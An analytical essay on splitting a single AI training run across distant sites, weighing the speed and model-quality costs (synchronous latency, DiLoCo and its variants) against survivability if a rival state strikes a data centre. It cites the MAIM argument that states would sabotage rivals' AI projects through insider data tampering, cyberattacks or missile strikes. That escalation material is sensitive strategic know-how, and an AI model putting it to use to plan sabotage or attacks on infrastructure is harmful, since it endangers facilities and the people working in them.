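# Dispersed AI training: what it costs in speed and what it buys in survivability

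## Why a state might split a training run across sites

Dispersed training means carrying out one AI training run at several distant sites under one owner's control. Developers have usually put tens of thousands of AI chips in one place, because the chips must exchange results throughout the run and short cables make the exchange fast. In the last few years the largest developers have started to spread single runs over more than one data centre, mainly for lack of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to obtain at a single location.

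A state racing a rival to some AI capability may also want to split its run in case the rival attacks. Training on one campus is quick and fairly simple to manage. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an engineering study by the research group Epoch AI, lists the drawbacks of using several sites: long network links add points of failure, saving and scheduling the run get more complicated, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. But a rival can destroy a single campus in one night. Suppose a run needs 120 days on chips divided equally among four sites, and an attack destroys one site on day 60. If the other three have a recent saved copy of the model and can keep training, they finish the second half in 80 days instead of 60. If all the chips had been on one campus and the attack destroyed it, the state would have to rebuild before it could resume.

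Companies' preference for giant sites gives only a rough idea of how much efficiency is lost by splitting a training run, because a developer that lost no speed by splitting would still prefer one set of permits and one network to debug. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes this preference as a sign that the loss is substantial, but that inference seems shaky.

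*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That inference is shaky, since a developer who lost no speed at all by splitting would still prefer one set of permits and one network to debug.")*

The best-known argument for expecting an attack comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would let a rival approach AI strong enough to give it lasting dominance, since such a system threatens everyone else whether the rival keeps or loses control of it. Other states would sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, each holds back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers. States could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage (an insider tampering with training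 data, or hackers quietly degrading the run), then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but also that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that satellites would easily spot a single government compound for building superintelligence. They consider burial a poor defence because construction could take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage the site. Other writers dispute whether MAIM would work, but even a planner who doubts it might worry about relying on a single campus.

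### What happens in a training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first and most tightly coupled stage of training, adjusts those weights until the model predicts text well. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the real text. They use the errors to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. They then update the weights slightly in that direction and take the next batch. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 went through about 235,000 updates, with 63 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in each batch.

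Data parallelism divides this work. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch and combines its gradient with the others. In simplified form, for *n* sites:

new weights = old weights − η × (s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ)

Here g₁ is the first site's gradient, s₁ is its share of the batch, and η sets the size of the step. Practical methods do more than subtract the combined gradient, but every site applies the same rule to the same sum, so copies that start identical stay identical. The sum also equals the gradient one campus would have computed from the whole batch, apart from rounding. So as long as the sites synchronise at every step, dispersal slows training but doesn't make the model worse.

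The copies have to agree because a gradient is a correction to one particular set of weights. If the weights at two sites differ, the average of their gradients corrects neither copy properly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that under strict agreement, no step can finish until every participant has finished, so one slow or broken device stalls the whole run. A run split across four sites in strict step is therefore more likely to stall at any given moment than a run on one campus. It gains survivability, the ability to finish after an attack, only if the remaining sites can drop the lost one and continue from a saved copy.

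Developers also split the model itself, dividing its layers or even single calculations among chips. This produces far more urgent traffic, which they try to keep on short links. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that delays between buildings are 30 times those within a rack. They keep each copy of the model inside one building and send only the data exchanged between copies from one building to another.

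### Speed, quality and how to compare them

Throughput is the amount of training data a system processes per unit of time. The throughput penalty is the share of that speed lost because chips wait for communication between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) defines goodput as the percentage of allocated cluster time that goes into useful steps, so failures and restarts lower it even when the network is fast. In an example from Meta's engineers that doesn't involve long distances, 100,000 chips train in lockstep, something fails every 18 minutes, and recovery takes 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

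Pretraining researchers often measure model quality, or how well the finished model performs, by perplexity. This is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model is choosing among for each next token, so lower is better. Quality suffers when sites stop synchronising at every step. In low-communication training, of which Google DeepMind's DiLoCo is the best-known family, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates, so the chips spend less time waiting but the copies drift further apart.

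*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) reports the time spent exchanging weights and the effect on model quality when a small model was trained on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. In a timing test with two groups of chips on the Finnish machine, each exchange, including saving the run, took about 110 seconds regardless of how often it happened. Exchanging every 100 steps took up 32% of the running time, while exchanging every 2,000 steps took up 3.1%. The three-site run reached a perplexity of 34.7, worse than the 28.2 of a central run with the same number of steps and tokens. I would not apply these numbers to a frontier model, because the test model had only 0.6 billion weights, about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's, and two of the three sites dropped out before the end.

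A state weighing dispersal needs to express lost time and lost model quality in one unit, the compute-equivalent penalty, which is the extra compute needed to cancel each loss. If chips spend a fraction *w* of their time waiting, the run takes 1/(1 − *w*) times as long, or 1.47 times at 32% and 1.03 times at 3.1%. For quality, let *q* be the factor by which compute must increase for the dispersed model to match one trained at a single site. Epoch AI interprets earlier DiLoCo results as showing that moving from one node to eight lowers quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. On the same chips, the whole run then takes about *q*/(1 − *w*) times as long. With *q* at 1.5 and *w* at 3.1%, that is 1.55 times, or 155 days instead of 100. These two inputs come from unrelated experiments, so the result only illustrates the conversion.

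### How far apart, and under whose control

The shortest form of dispersal puts copies in neighbouring buildings, as Meta does. A wider form links campuses within a region. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a single cluster spanning 83 km of fibre, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Sites can also be in different regions of a country. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A Microsoft manager quoted in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", but Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the link's purpose more broadly, as allocating many kinds of AI work among sites. Google has trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second,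 according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* (2026). The supercomputer experiment, which spanned continents, used a model one-twentieth the size of Google's. For most states, training across continents would also mean putting chips on foreign soil.

Sites need to be farther apart to survive an attack than to draw on separate power supplies. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites next to American gas plants with spare capacity. Based on the plants' coordinates, two in Georgia are about 300 metres apart and two in New Jersey are about 1.1 km apart. Each pair counts as two sources of electricity, but a single raid, or damage to equipment they share, might disable both sites. The distance needed depends on the weapon and on what the sites have in common, and a small country may not have enough room.

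Ownership matters as much as distance when one reads the evidence. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" for runs across distant sites with a central coordinator, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and "decentralised training" for runs on chips that a community contributes without one. A state's dispersed run is distributed in this sense. (Usage is loose, and Epoch AI calls both kinds decentralised.)

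Volunteer runs face much harsher conditions than a state's would. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-weight model for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer hardware on internet connections, and got 63% of the efficiency of a central baseline. Epoch AI puts consumer upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second, and the 83 km link that WEKA advertises would carry over two million times as much. A state with its own fibre should therefore lose less speed than volunteers do. Volunteer runs don't show that the method works at the frontier, because at the end of 2025 the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. They are more instructive about tolerating losses. The 40-day run absorbed 607 departures, although each removed only one machine among hundreds, while a missile could remove a quarter of the chips at once.

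A state racing a rival to a given capability has to weigh the time it would lose by splitting a training run against the strike risk it would avoid. A slowdown factor of 1.05 adds five days to a 100-day run, and a factor of 1.55 adds almost eight weeks. The risk avoided is the reduction in the chance that an attack stops the programme. This can be far smaller than the chance of an attack, because dispersal offers little protection if the rival can hit four sites as easily as one. How much the delay matters depends on the state's lead, meaning how much sooner it expects to reach the capability than its rival. A state a year ahead could lose eight weeks and still arrive first, but a state one month ahead would fall behind.

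## The speed cost of keeping distant sites in step

Synchronous training combines gradients at every step. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, reported that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok all relied on it. Because this method leaves the model's quality unchanged, distance between sites only adds training time, most of which a planner can estimate by calculation.

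### How long one exchange takes

A signal in glass fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, so it needs 5 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 km away, however little data it carries. This is the propagation delay. The sender also needs time to push the data through the link, which equals the volume of data divided by the link's bandwidth, or capacity in bits per second. So

t = d + V/B

where t is the time for one exchange, d the propagation delay, V the volume and B the bandwidth. If each number in the gradient takes up 16 bits, V is roughly 16 times the number of weights in the model. Epoch AI gives the example of a business internet connection with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds. A model with 560 million weights produces 9 gigabits of gradient, so one exchange takes 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 second. A model with a trillion weights would need almost 27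 minutes on the same line, at every step.

If the chips sit idle during the exchange, a step that needs c seconds of computing takes c + t seconds, and the run gets longer by the fraction t/c. With 5 seconds of computing and a quarter of a second of exchange, that is 5%, or five extra days on a 100-day run. (The throughput penalty *w*, as a share of speed, is t/(c + t), or 4.8% here. The slowdown factor 1/(1 − *w*) is then simply 1 + t/c.)

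At worst, the chips sit completely idle while sites exchange gradients. But chips compute the gradient one layer at a time, starting from the end of the model, and can send finished layers while they compute the rest. When this overlap works well, the chips wait for the full transfer of only one layer, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard.

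A planner who has decided how much delay to accept can turn the formula round to find the bandwidth to buy. If p is the largest acceptable value of t/c, then

B = V/(pc − d)

The denominator is the time left for sending data after subtracting the signal's travel time. As it approaches zero, the bandwidth needed grows without limit. Without overlap, distance therefore causes a slowdown of at least d/c, however much fibre is added.

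Sources disagree about how far apart sites can be, but the length of a training step matters at least as much as the length of the cable between them. Patel and colleagues put the round trip between the American coasts at 43.2 milliseconds, excluding equipment delays, and thought standard synchronous training would struggle with it. That delay is less than 1% of a 5-second step but almost 9% of a half-second step.

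### A 10-gigawatt run over 4,800 km

The most detailed public design for a run of this kind is Epoch AI's, from October 2025. It links the 23 sites beside gas plants described earlier with a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre through the eastern United States. The sites would house about 3.7 million chips and train a model with 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are used for each token. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens, using about 100 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

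At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, so finishing in 100 days allows 4.75 seconds for each. The gradient has 72 trillion 16-bit values, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). Each site adds its own contribution as pieces of the gradient travel both ways round the ring, so each link carries 22/23 of the gradient in each direction. On links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps), that takes 184 milliseconds, and propagation adds 24, for a total of 208 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to about 220. Either figure adds between 4% and 5% to each step, so the claim of at most five extra days holds, given the assumptions.

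Reducing the slowdown much further would require far more bandwidth. According to the bandwidth formula, holding it to 5% takes links of about 5.2 Pbps, and holding it to 1% takes about 47 Pbps. The slowdown cannot fall below 0.5%, or half a day.

The assumptions are more likely to be wrong than the arithmetic. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of Epoch AI's design, with no overlap between computing and communication.

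| Change to the design | Computing time per step | Time per exchange | Days added to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 s | 0.21 s | 4 |
| Batch of 730 million tokens | 3.15 s | 0.21 s | 7 |
| Batch of 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 s | 0.21 s | 76 |
| Twice the weights, same computing time | 4.75 s | 0.39 s | 8 |
| Links of 1 Pbps | 4.75 s | 1.13 s | 24 |
| Links of 136 terabits per second | 4.75 s | 8.1 s | 171 |

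The slowdown depends most on batch size. Developers can't raise it freely because extra tokens beyond the critical batch size hardly improve the gradient, so most of the compute spent on them is wasted. Epoch AI gets its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from research in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens. These figures are compatible if the square-root rule holds, because the hypothetical run uses 2,000 trillion tokens, far more than any recent one. Scaling up from DeepSeek-V3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, gives a batch size of roughly 730 million, at which the slowdown is still only 7%. But nobody has tested the rule with that much data. If the batch had to stay at 63 million,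 propagation delay would add nearly nine days even with unlimited bandwidth.

Doubling every part of a model doubles the gradient, but it also doubles the calculation in each step, so on the same chips the percentage slowdown hardly changes. The slowdown grows when the state buys more chips to keep to its 100 days, because the steps then stay short while the exchanges get longer. It also grows when developers add weights that most tokens never use, as in a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts but still has to exchange gradients for all of them. On Meta's test network, Li and colleagues found that with 128 experts and very scarce bandwidth between clusters, data parallelism was a poor choice for the long link, and splitting the model's layers between the clusters ran 49% faster. Each cluster then holds only part of the model, however, which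 is a drawback for a state expecting an attack.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with roughly $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is under 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, which excludes another $150 billion for chips. The arithmetic is right, but the list of parts looks incomplete. It omits the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The design needs about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits each, which would cost $1.7 billion at an assumed $5,000 apiece. The allowance for amplifiers, at most $4.8 million, also seems low. Patel and colleagues say that long routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, and across 240 fibre strands the allowance comes to at most about $400 per amplifier. Even if the network cost $5 billion, that would be about 2% of the cost of the buildings and chips.

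It is less certain that anyone could build links of this capacity soon. The design needs 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, between each pair of neighbouring sites. *GeoPipe* (2025), a proposal for training over an optical network designed to lose no data, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres impractical. Patel and colleagues thought links between campuses could reach 5 Pbps in the near future within one region, but only 1 Pbps between regions. They add that trenching and permits make up most of the cost, so a builder who is digging anyway can lay extra fibre cheaply. A government could speed up permitting more easily than a company could. At 1 Pbps the same run would take up to 124 days, which a state with a comfortable lead might still accept.

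### What companies have measured

NVIDIA has published the clearest measurement of the slowdown over a distance that might matter in an attack. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips in a single Chicago data centre, then on the same number divided equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run kept over 96% of the single-site throughput. The share of the chips' theoretical speed that went into training fell from 51% to 49%.

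The method explains much of the result. Chips within each site first combined their gradients. The two sites then exchanged only these combined gradients, split into chunks so that much of the traffic could travel while the chips were computing, and each site passed the fully combined gradients back to its own chips. The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, about twice what 1,000 km of straight fibre would give, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay.

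NVIDIA was demonstrating its own software, and its report has small inconsistencies. For example, it lists 3,072 chips, but 375 machines with eight chips each make 3,000. The same mismatch appears on both sides of the comparison, so it probably doesn't change the ratio much. The difference in scale is a bigger concern, since Epoch AI's design has over a thousand times as many chips. NVIDIA also doesn't give the bandwidth between the sites, so a planner can't use the formula to extrapolate the 4% to a larger run.

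In July 2026 two companies announced a faster link over a shorter distance. WhiteFiber, which rents out AI computing, had joined two of its data centres 83 km apart using equipment from DriveNets, a network supplier. WhiteFiber (2026) reported a bandwidth of 111.2 terabits per second (Tbps) and a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, within 8% of the physical limit, and called these initial research results. On the same day, DriveNets (2026) described the link as proven at production scale. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the link was on sale by October at 136 Tbps over 12 strands of fibre.

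These are impressive figures for a network, but they are weak evidence about training speed. Haim, in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, writes for DriveNets that throughput stayed close to same-site levels in several kinds of training, which is too vague to calculate a speed penalty from. According to DriveNets, the validation compared racks of chips within one site with one rack at each site. If the training tests used the same arrangement, they can hardly have strained the link. Even the larger racks in Epoch AI's design can each send out only 28.8 Tbps, about a quarter of the capacity announced in July.

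By the formula, a 136 Tbps link would carry the gradient of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, in about 80 milliseconds, or 1.6% of a 5-second step. Two sites 83 km apart would therefore lose almost no speed when training a model of that size. For Epoch AI's 72 trillion weights, the same capacity would stretch a 100-day run to 271 days. Deaton, in *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research*, reports a longer link, with 57.6 Tbps over 300 km, which the American research network Internet2 built for an unnamed company. *GeoPipe*'s objection therefore looks too broad for links of this kind, but still reasonable for the petabit links of a 10-gigawatt run.

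NVIDIA advertises another networking product as giving up to 1.9 times the exchange bandwidth of ordinary network equipment over 10 km. Both are compared at the same distance, so the figure doesn't measure how much slower training is than at a single site.

### Evidence at larger scale

Meta's experience comes much closer to frontier scale. Li and colleagues report that since Llama 4 the company has run synchronous training on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings, with high utilisation. About 11% of the traffic passes between buildings. The account is more useful than marketing material because Meta isn't selling the network, but most of the authors work there and nobody outside the company has checked the runs. The buildings are also fairly close together, towards the lower end of a range that starts at about ten kilometres.

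Li and colleagues simulated a 100,000-chip run on software that Meta uses in production. When they raised the delay on the links between buildings from 50 microseconds, equivalent to about 10 km of fibre, to 1,000 microseconds, or about 200 km, each step took 7% longer. This slowdown is larger than NVIDIA's, although the distance is only a fifth as long, and it excludes any slowdown from the first 10 km.

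The likely reason is that Meta's layout sends many messages per step. Each chip stores only a slice of the model, fetches the weights for a layer when it needs them and sends back the gradients for that layer afterwards. One of the simulated layouts required 62 separate exchanges in every step. Each exchange that can't overlap with computing adds a propagation delay, so the formula becomes t = kd + V/B, where k is the number of these delays. Epoch AI counts one trip round its ring. With 62 trips and no overlap, propagation would take 1.5 seconds per step and add 31 days to the run. Combining gradients inside each site first, as NVIDIA did, avoids most of this delay.

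Lost data is a more serious problem. The sender learns that a packet is missing only after a round trip, and the standard method then resends that packet and everything that followed it. When Li and colleagues simulated the loss of one packet in 5,000 on the 200 km links, the slowdown rose from 7% to 30%. So a state could install enough bandwidth and still lose a month on a 100-day run because of poor-quality links. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as those inside a building. Epoch AI's estimate allows for about one resent packet per exchange, which adds a millisecond. The remedies include sending spare data in advance and, as Haim describes for the WhiteFiber link, fitting switches with enough memory to absorb bursts of traffic without overflowing.

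Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have worked over longer distances than Meta but have disclosed less. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centres, and that Google's software could run one synchronous job across several campuses in a region. Google's sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs were about 15 miles apart, with another 50 miles away in Lincoln. Patel and colleagues also described a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI to link very large campuses for training runs spanning the country. Part of that network now exists as Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* describes the linked sites as one distributed system for frontier models. None of these accounts gives a throughput penalty or shows that a single synchronous run has used both Microsoft sites.

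The evidence supports a slowdown of about 4% to 7% for a well-built synchronous run over a few hundred to a thousand kilometres. The evidence is thin near a thousand kilometres, where it comes from one demonstration with 3,072 chips. A 30% slowdown is quite possible on bad links. No run has yet tested Epoch AI's figure at the scale of Epoch's design.

### One missing site stops the run

Patel and colleagues note that one chip running 10% slow makes a whole synchronous run 10% slow. They describe a ByteDance run in which slow chips gradually accumulated and cut utilisation from 40% to 30% before engineers removed them. Local engineers can replace a chip in minutes or hours, but a site with a cooling fault may hold back the others for days.

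Losing any one site stops the whole run. In Epoch AI's design, the smallest site, next to the Rockford II plant in Illinois, has 307 megawatts, or 3% of the total. Its loss would idle the other 97% until operators removed it from the run. This can happen without an attack. If each of the 23 sites were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be unavailable 21% of the time, compared with 1% for a single campus with the same record. Two cuts in the fibre ring would also split the sites into two groups unable to reach each other.

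The throughput penalty does not measure whether a run would survive an attack. A state could build a network good enough to lose only five days in 100, and any one of 23 successful strikes would still stop the run. According to Lagonsin, WhiteFiber says that work on its linked data centres can continue if one goes offline, but the published tests measured speed with both sites running. Avraham and colleagues describe how operators of synchronous systems handle failures by adding frequent saved copies, spare machines and automatic restarts around the training method. After a strike, these measures would have to cope with the loss of a whole site, which is a problem for fault-tolerant training methods.

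How the model is laid out across sites determines where the survivors can restart after a strike. If each site holds a complete copy, every survivor has the weights from the latest completed step, so the strike destroys chips but little progress. If the sites share one copy in slices, as in the layout Meta has used between buildings, losing a site means losing part of the current model, and the others must go back to a saved copy stored elsewhere. Keeping whole copies takes more memory. Li and colleagues tested an arrangement of this kind on a 17-billion-weight model and found it slightly slower than slicing when bandwidth was moderately scarce, but about 7% faster when it was very scarce. A state with very little bandwidth between its sites would therefore have reason to choose the safer layout even if it expected no attack.

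## The quality cost of communicating less often

A state that can't get petabit links can still train quickly on distant sites if the sites exchange updates less often. On links of 136 terabits per second, Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would need 171 extra days if the sites exchanged updates at every step. With one exchange every 100 steps, it would need fewer than two extra days, even if the chips sat idle during each exchange. The best measurements of how less frequent exchanges affect the model's quality come from DiLoCo and its descendants.

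### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, took a method that other researchers had invented for training on mobile phones and adapted it to a few clusters of AI chips. Each cluster, or learner, holds a full copy of the model. All learners start a round with the same weights, θ. Learner i then takes H ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting the others. In each of these inner steps it computes a gradient gᵢ and updates its copy:

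θᵢ ← θᵢ − γA(gᵢ)

Here γ is the size of the step, and A stands for AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which scales the correction to each weight according to recent gradients. (AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly, which the equation leaves out.)

After H steps, each learner works out how far its copy has moved, and the learners average the results:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

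The average, Δ, is the outer gradient. An outer optimiser uses it to update the shared weights:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is a running total of past outer gradients, whose weights shrink by a factor μ each round, and η is the size of the outer step. Every learner then copies the new θ and starts the next round. The sites need the long-distance link only to compute Δ, once every H steps.

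Suppose one weight starts the first round at 0.50 and two learners move it to 0.46 and 0.42. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.44, so the outer gradient is 0.06. With η at 0.7 and μ at 0.9, the values Douillard and colleagues chose, the outer optimiser moves the weight further, to 0.42. They also tried plain averaging and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, as the outer optimiser, and both did clearly worse.

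### Why the copies drift apart

At the first inner step, all learners compute gradients from the same weights. From the second step on, the weights differ slightly because each learner has seen different text. The differences build up until the next exchange, so a larger H allows more drift. Adding learners can also increase drift. If they share a batch of fixed size, each learner processes fewer tokens per step, which makes its steps noisier.

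Averaging the sites' weights ends their disagreement, but the result isn't always the best model. For example, two sites with different data might train a toy model with a single weight, x. The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, is x²/2 at one site and 3(x − 1)²/2 at the other. The average of the two losses is lowest at x = 0.75, and sites that synchronise at every step will find that point. If each site instead trains until it fits its own data, one ends at 0 and the other at 1. Their average is 0.5, where the average loss is a third higher than at 0.75. The next round starts and ends at 0.5, so the outer gradient is zero and no outer optimiser can help.

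A state controls its own data and can give every site the same mixture, which removes most of this problem. It may not need to, though. Douillard and colleagues trained eight learners on text divided at random and another eight on text sorted by similarity. The final perplexity was 15.08 with random division and 15.02 with sorting, so sorting did no visible harm.

Random batches still push the copies in different directions, and two good sets of weights don't always average to a good one. Douillard and colleagues suspected that larger models suffer less from this interference. If so, a state training a very large model should lose less quality than the small experimental models did. They had tested only models of up to 400 million weights, and said the idea needed checking.

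### Sending the model in pieces

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, since the whole model still crosses the link in one burst while the chips wait. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with 20-second steps. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required 687 gigabits per second with an exchange at every step, and 72 with DiLoCo exchanging every 100 steps (H = 100). A hundredfold cut in traffic therefore reduced the required bandwidth less than tenfold, probably because ordinary data parallelism sends much of its traffic while the chips are computing.

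Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to deal with this.

They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and sent each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and H at 100, for example, one is sent over the link after steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other after steps 150, 250 and so on. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so peak traffic falls by a factor of eight. Total traffic stays the same because each fragment is still sent once every 100 steps.

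They also let the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the result arrives a few steps later, each learner uses it to apply the outer update to the older shared weights, then blends the updated weights with its current ones. This makes distance almost irrelevant, because light in fibre covers 20,000 km in a tenth of a second and training steps at this scale take several seconds. The delay raised the loss by less than 0.2% for overlaps of up to ten steps, and the team recommended no more than five.

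Compression reduces the total amount of data sent. The learners send each number in the outer gradient in 4 bits, then add the numbers up at full precision. Douillard and colleagues found that this didn't reduce quality, but that dropping some of the numbers clearly did.

The main test of Streaming DiLoCo trained a model with a billion weights on two learners that exchanged updates every 100 steps. On 25 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo sent 1.1 terabytes between the learners and reached a loss of 2.66, compared with 441 terabytes and a loss of 2.67 for standard training. With ten times the data, both reached 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored the same or slightly better on two common-sense tests. On a set of easy science questions, it scored about two points lower at the smallest and largest amounts of data and the same in between, so the difference may be noise. For two learners at this size,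 the results support the title's claim of progress "towards a distributed free lunch" fairly well.

But DiLoCo needs more memory. Standard training with Adam stores three numbers per weight, while DiLoCo stores five because it adds the old shared weights and the running total v. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra numbers in cheaper memory and fetch them a fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion weights, the team estimated the extra load on the chips at 2%.

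### How large the gap is

The original DiLoCo beat one standard training baseline and lost to another. Douillard, Feng and colleagues first trained a model with 150 million weights in the ordinary way, then continued with eight learners communicating every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity of 15.02. With the same compute, standard training reached 15.30 using an eightfold batch and 14.72 using the normal batch for eight times as many steps. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so DiLoCo's loss was 0.7% lower than the first baseline's and 0.75% higher than the second's. On one learner's chips, the second baseline would take eight times as long as DiLoCo, which a racing state could hardly accept, but its lower loss shows that DiLoCo used its compute less efficiently than the best available method.

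Charles and colleagues ran a much more careful comparison. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with 20 tokens per weight and H at 30, and tuned the batch size and step sizes separately for each method. They then used trends fitted to these results to choose settings for two larger models. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to standard training.

| Weights in the model | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
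|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Using more learners makes the model worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models, as Douillard and colleagues had guessed. Charles and colleagues conclude from this that DiLoCo scales better than standard training. The table supports their conclusion up to 2.4 billion weights, but not in its last two rows. With four learners, the gap stopped shrinking when the model was about 0.3% worse than with standard training. The fitted curves had predicted that it would draw level at around 4 billion weights and be about 0.4% better at 10 billion.

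That failure doesn't refute the trend, because the two largest models used predicted settings instead of tuned ones. With a single learner at 10 billion weights, two reasonable ways of predicting the settings gave losses of 2.103 and 2.086, a difference of 0.8%, which is larger than any difference between the methods at that size. A state can't keep repeating a frontier run to find the best settings, so it may lose more through poor tuning than through drift.

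DiLoCo with one learner is a fairer baseline than standard training for measuring the quality lost to dispersal, because a state with a single campus could use it too. With one learner there is nothing to exchange, so DiLoCo is standard training with an extra update every 30 steps. It beat standard training at every size. Against this baseline, two learners at 10 billion weights show no penalty, four show 0.5%, and eight at 2.4 billion weights show 1.5%.

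The interval between exchanges, H, seems to matter less than the number of learners. In the 2023 experiments, eight learners trained a model with 150 million weights, and raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%, or about 1% in loss. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 and found that loss rose slowly with H, and more slowly in larger models. The exception was H = 1, which did worst of all. Drift can't explain that result, but a plausible reason is that the outer optimiser's momentum then acts on every noisy step instead of on the net movement over many steps.

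DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches. For a model with 10 billion weights, the fitted rules predict that the best batch size for two learners is about three times that for standard training. A state could therefore use more chips on each step before the extra tokens stop helping, and finish sooner. Comparing losses doesn't capture this benefit, but in a race it could offset a small gap in loss.

None of these results supports treating every site as a learner. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to all their models up to 2.4 billion weights, in which loss rises in proportion to the number of learners to the power 0.0116. With a learner at each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design, loss would be 3.7% higher than with one learner. The true figure may be much lower, because the formula ignores how the penalty for extra learners shrinks as models grow, and 23 is well beyond the eight learners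 tested. But in the 2023 experiments, going from 8 learners to 64 used eight times as much compute and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A state with many sites would do better to group neighbouring ones into two to four learners, synchronise the sites within each group at every training step over good fibre, and use DiLoCo only between groups.

### Better optimisers and uneven clusters

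Part of the gap comes from the choice of inner optimiser. In *MuLoCo* (ICML 2026), Thérien, Huang and colleagues replaced AdamW with Muon, which evens out the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that a few strong directions don't dominate. They trained models from 150 million to 3 billion weights with 20 tokens per weight, and tuned the batch size, inner and outer step sizes and weight decay for each.

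MuLoCo beat DiLoCo in every case, as expected, since Muon tends to beat AdamW on a single site as well. More importantly, when each method was compared with its own single-site version, MuLoCo lost less than DiLoCo as the number of learners grew, and this advantage held in the larger models. Thérien and colleagues also found that MuLoCo tolerates much larger batches. A state using eight learners might therefore be able to reduce the 1.1% penalty in the table by using Muon, but the size of the reduction at frontier scale is unknown.

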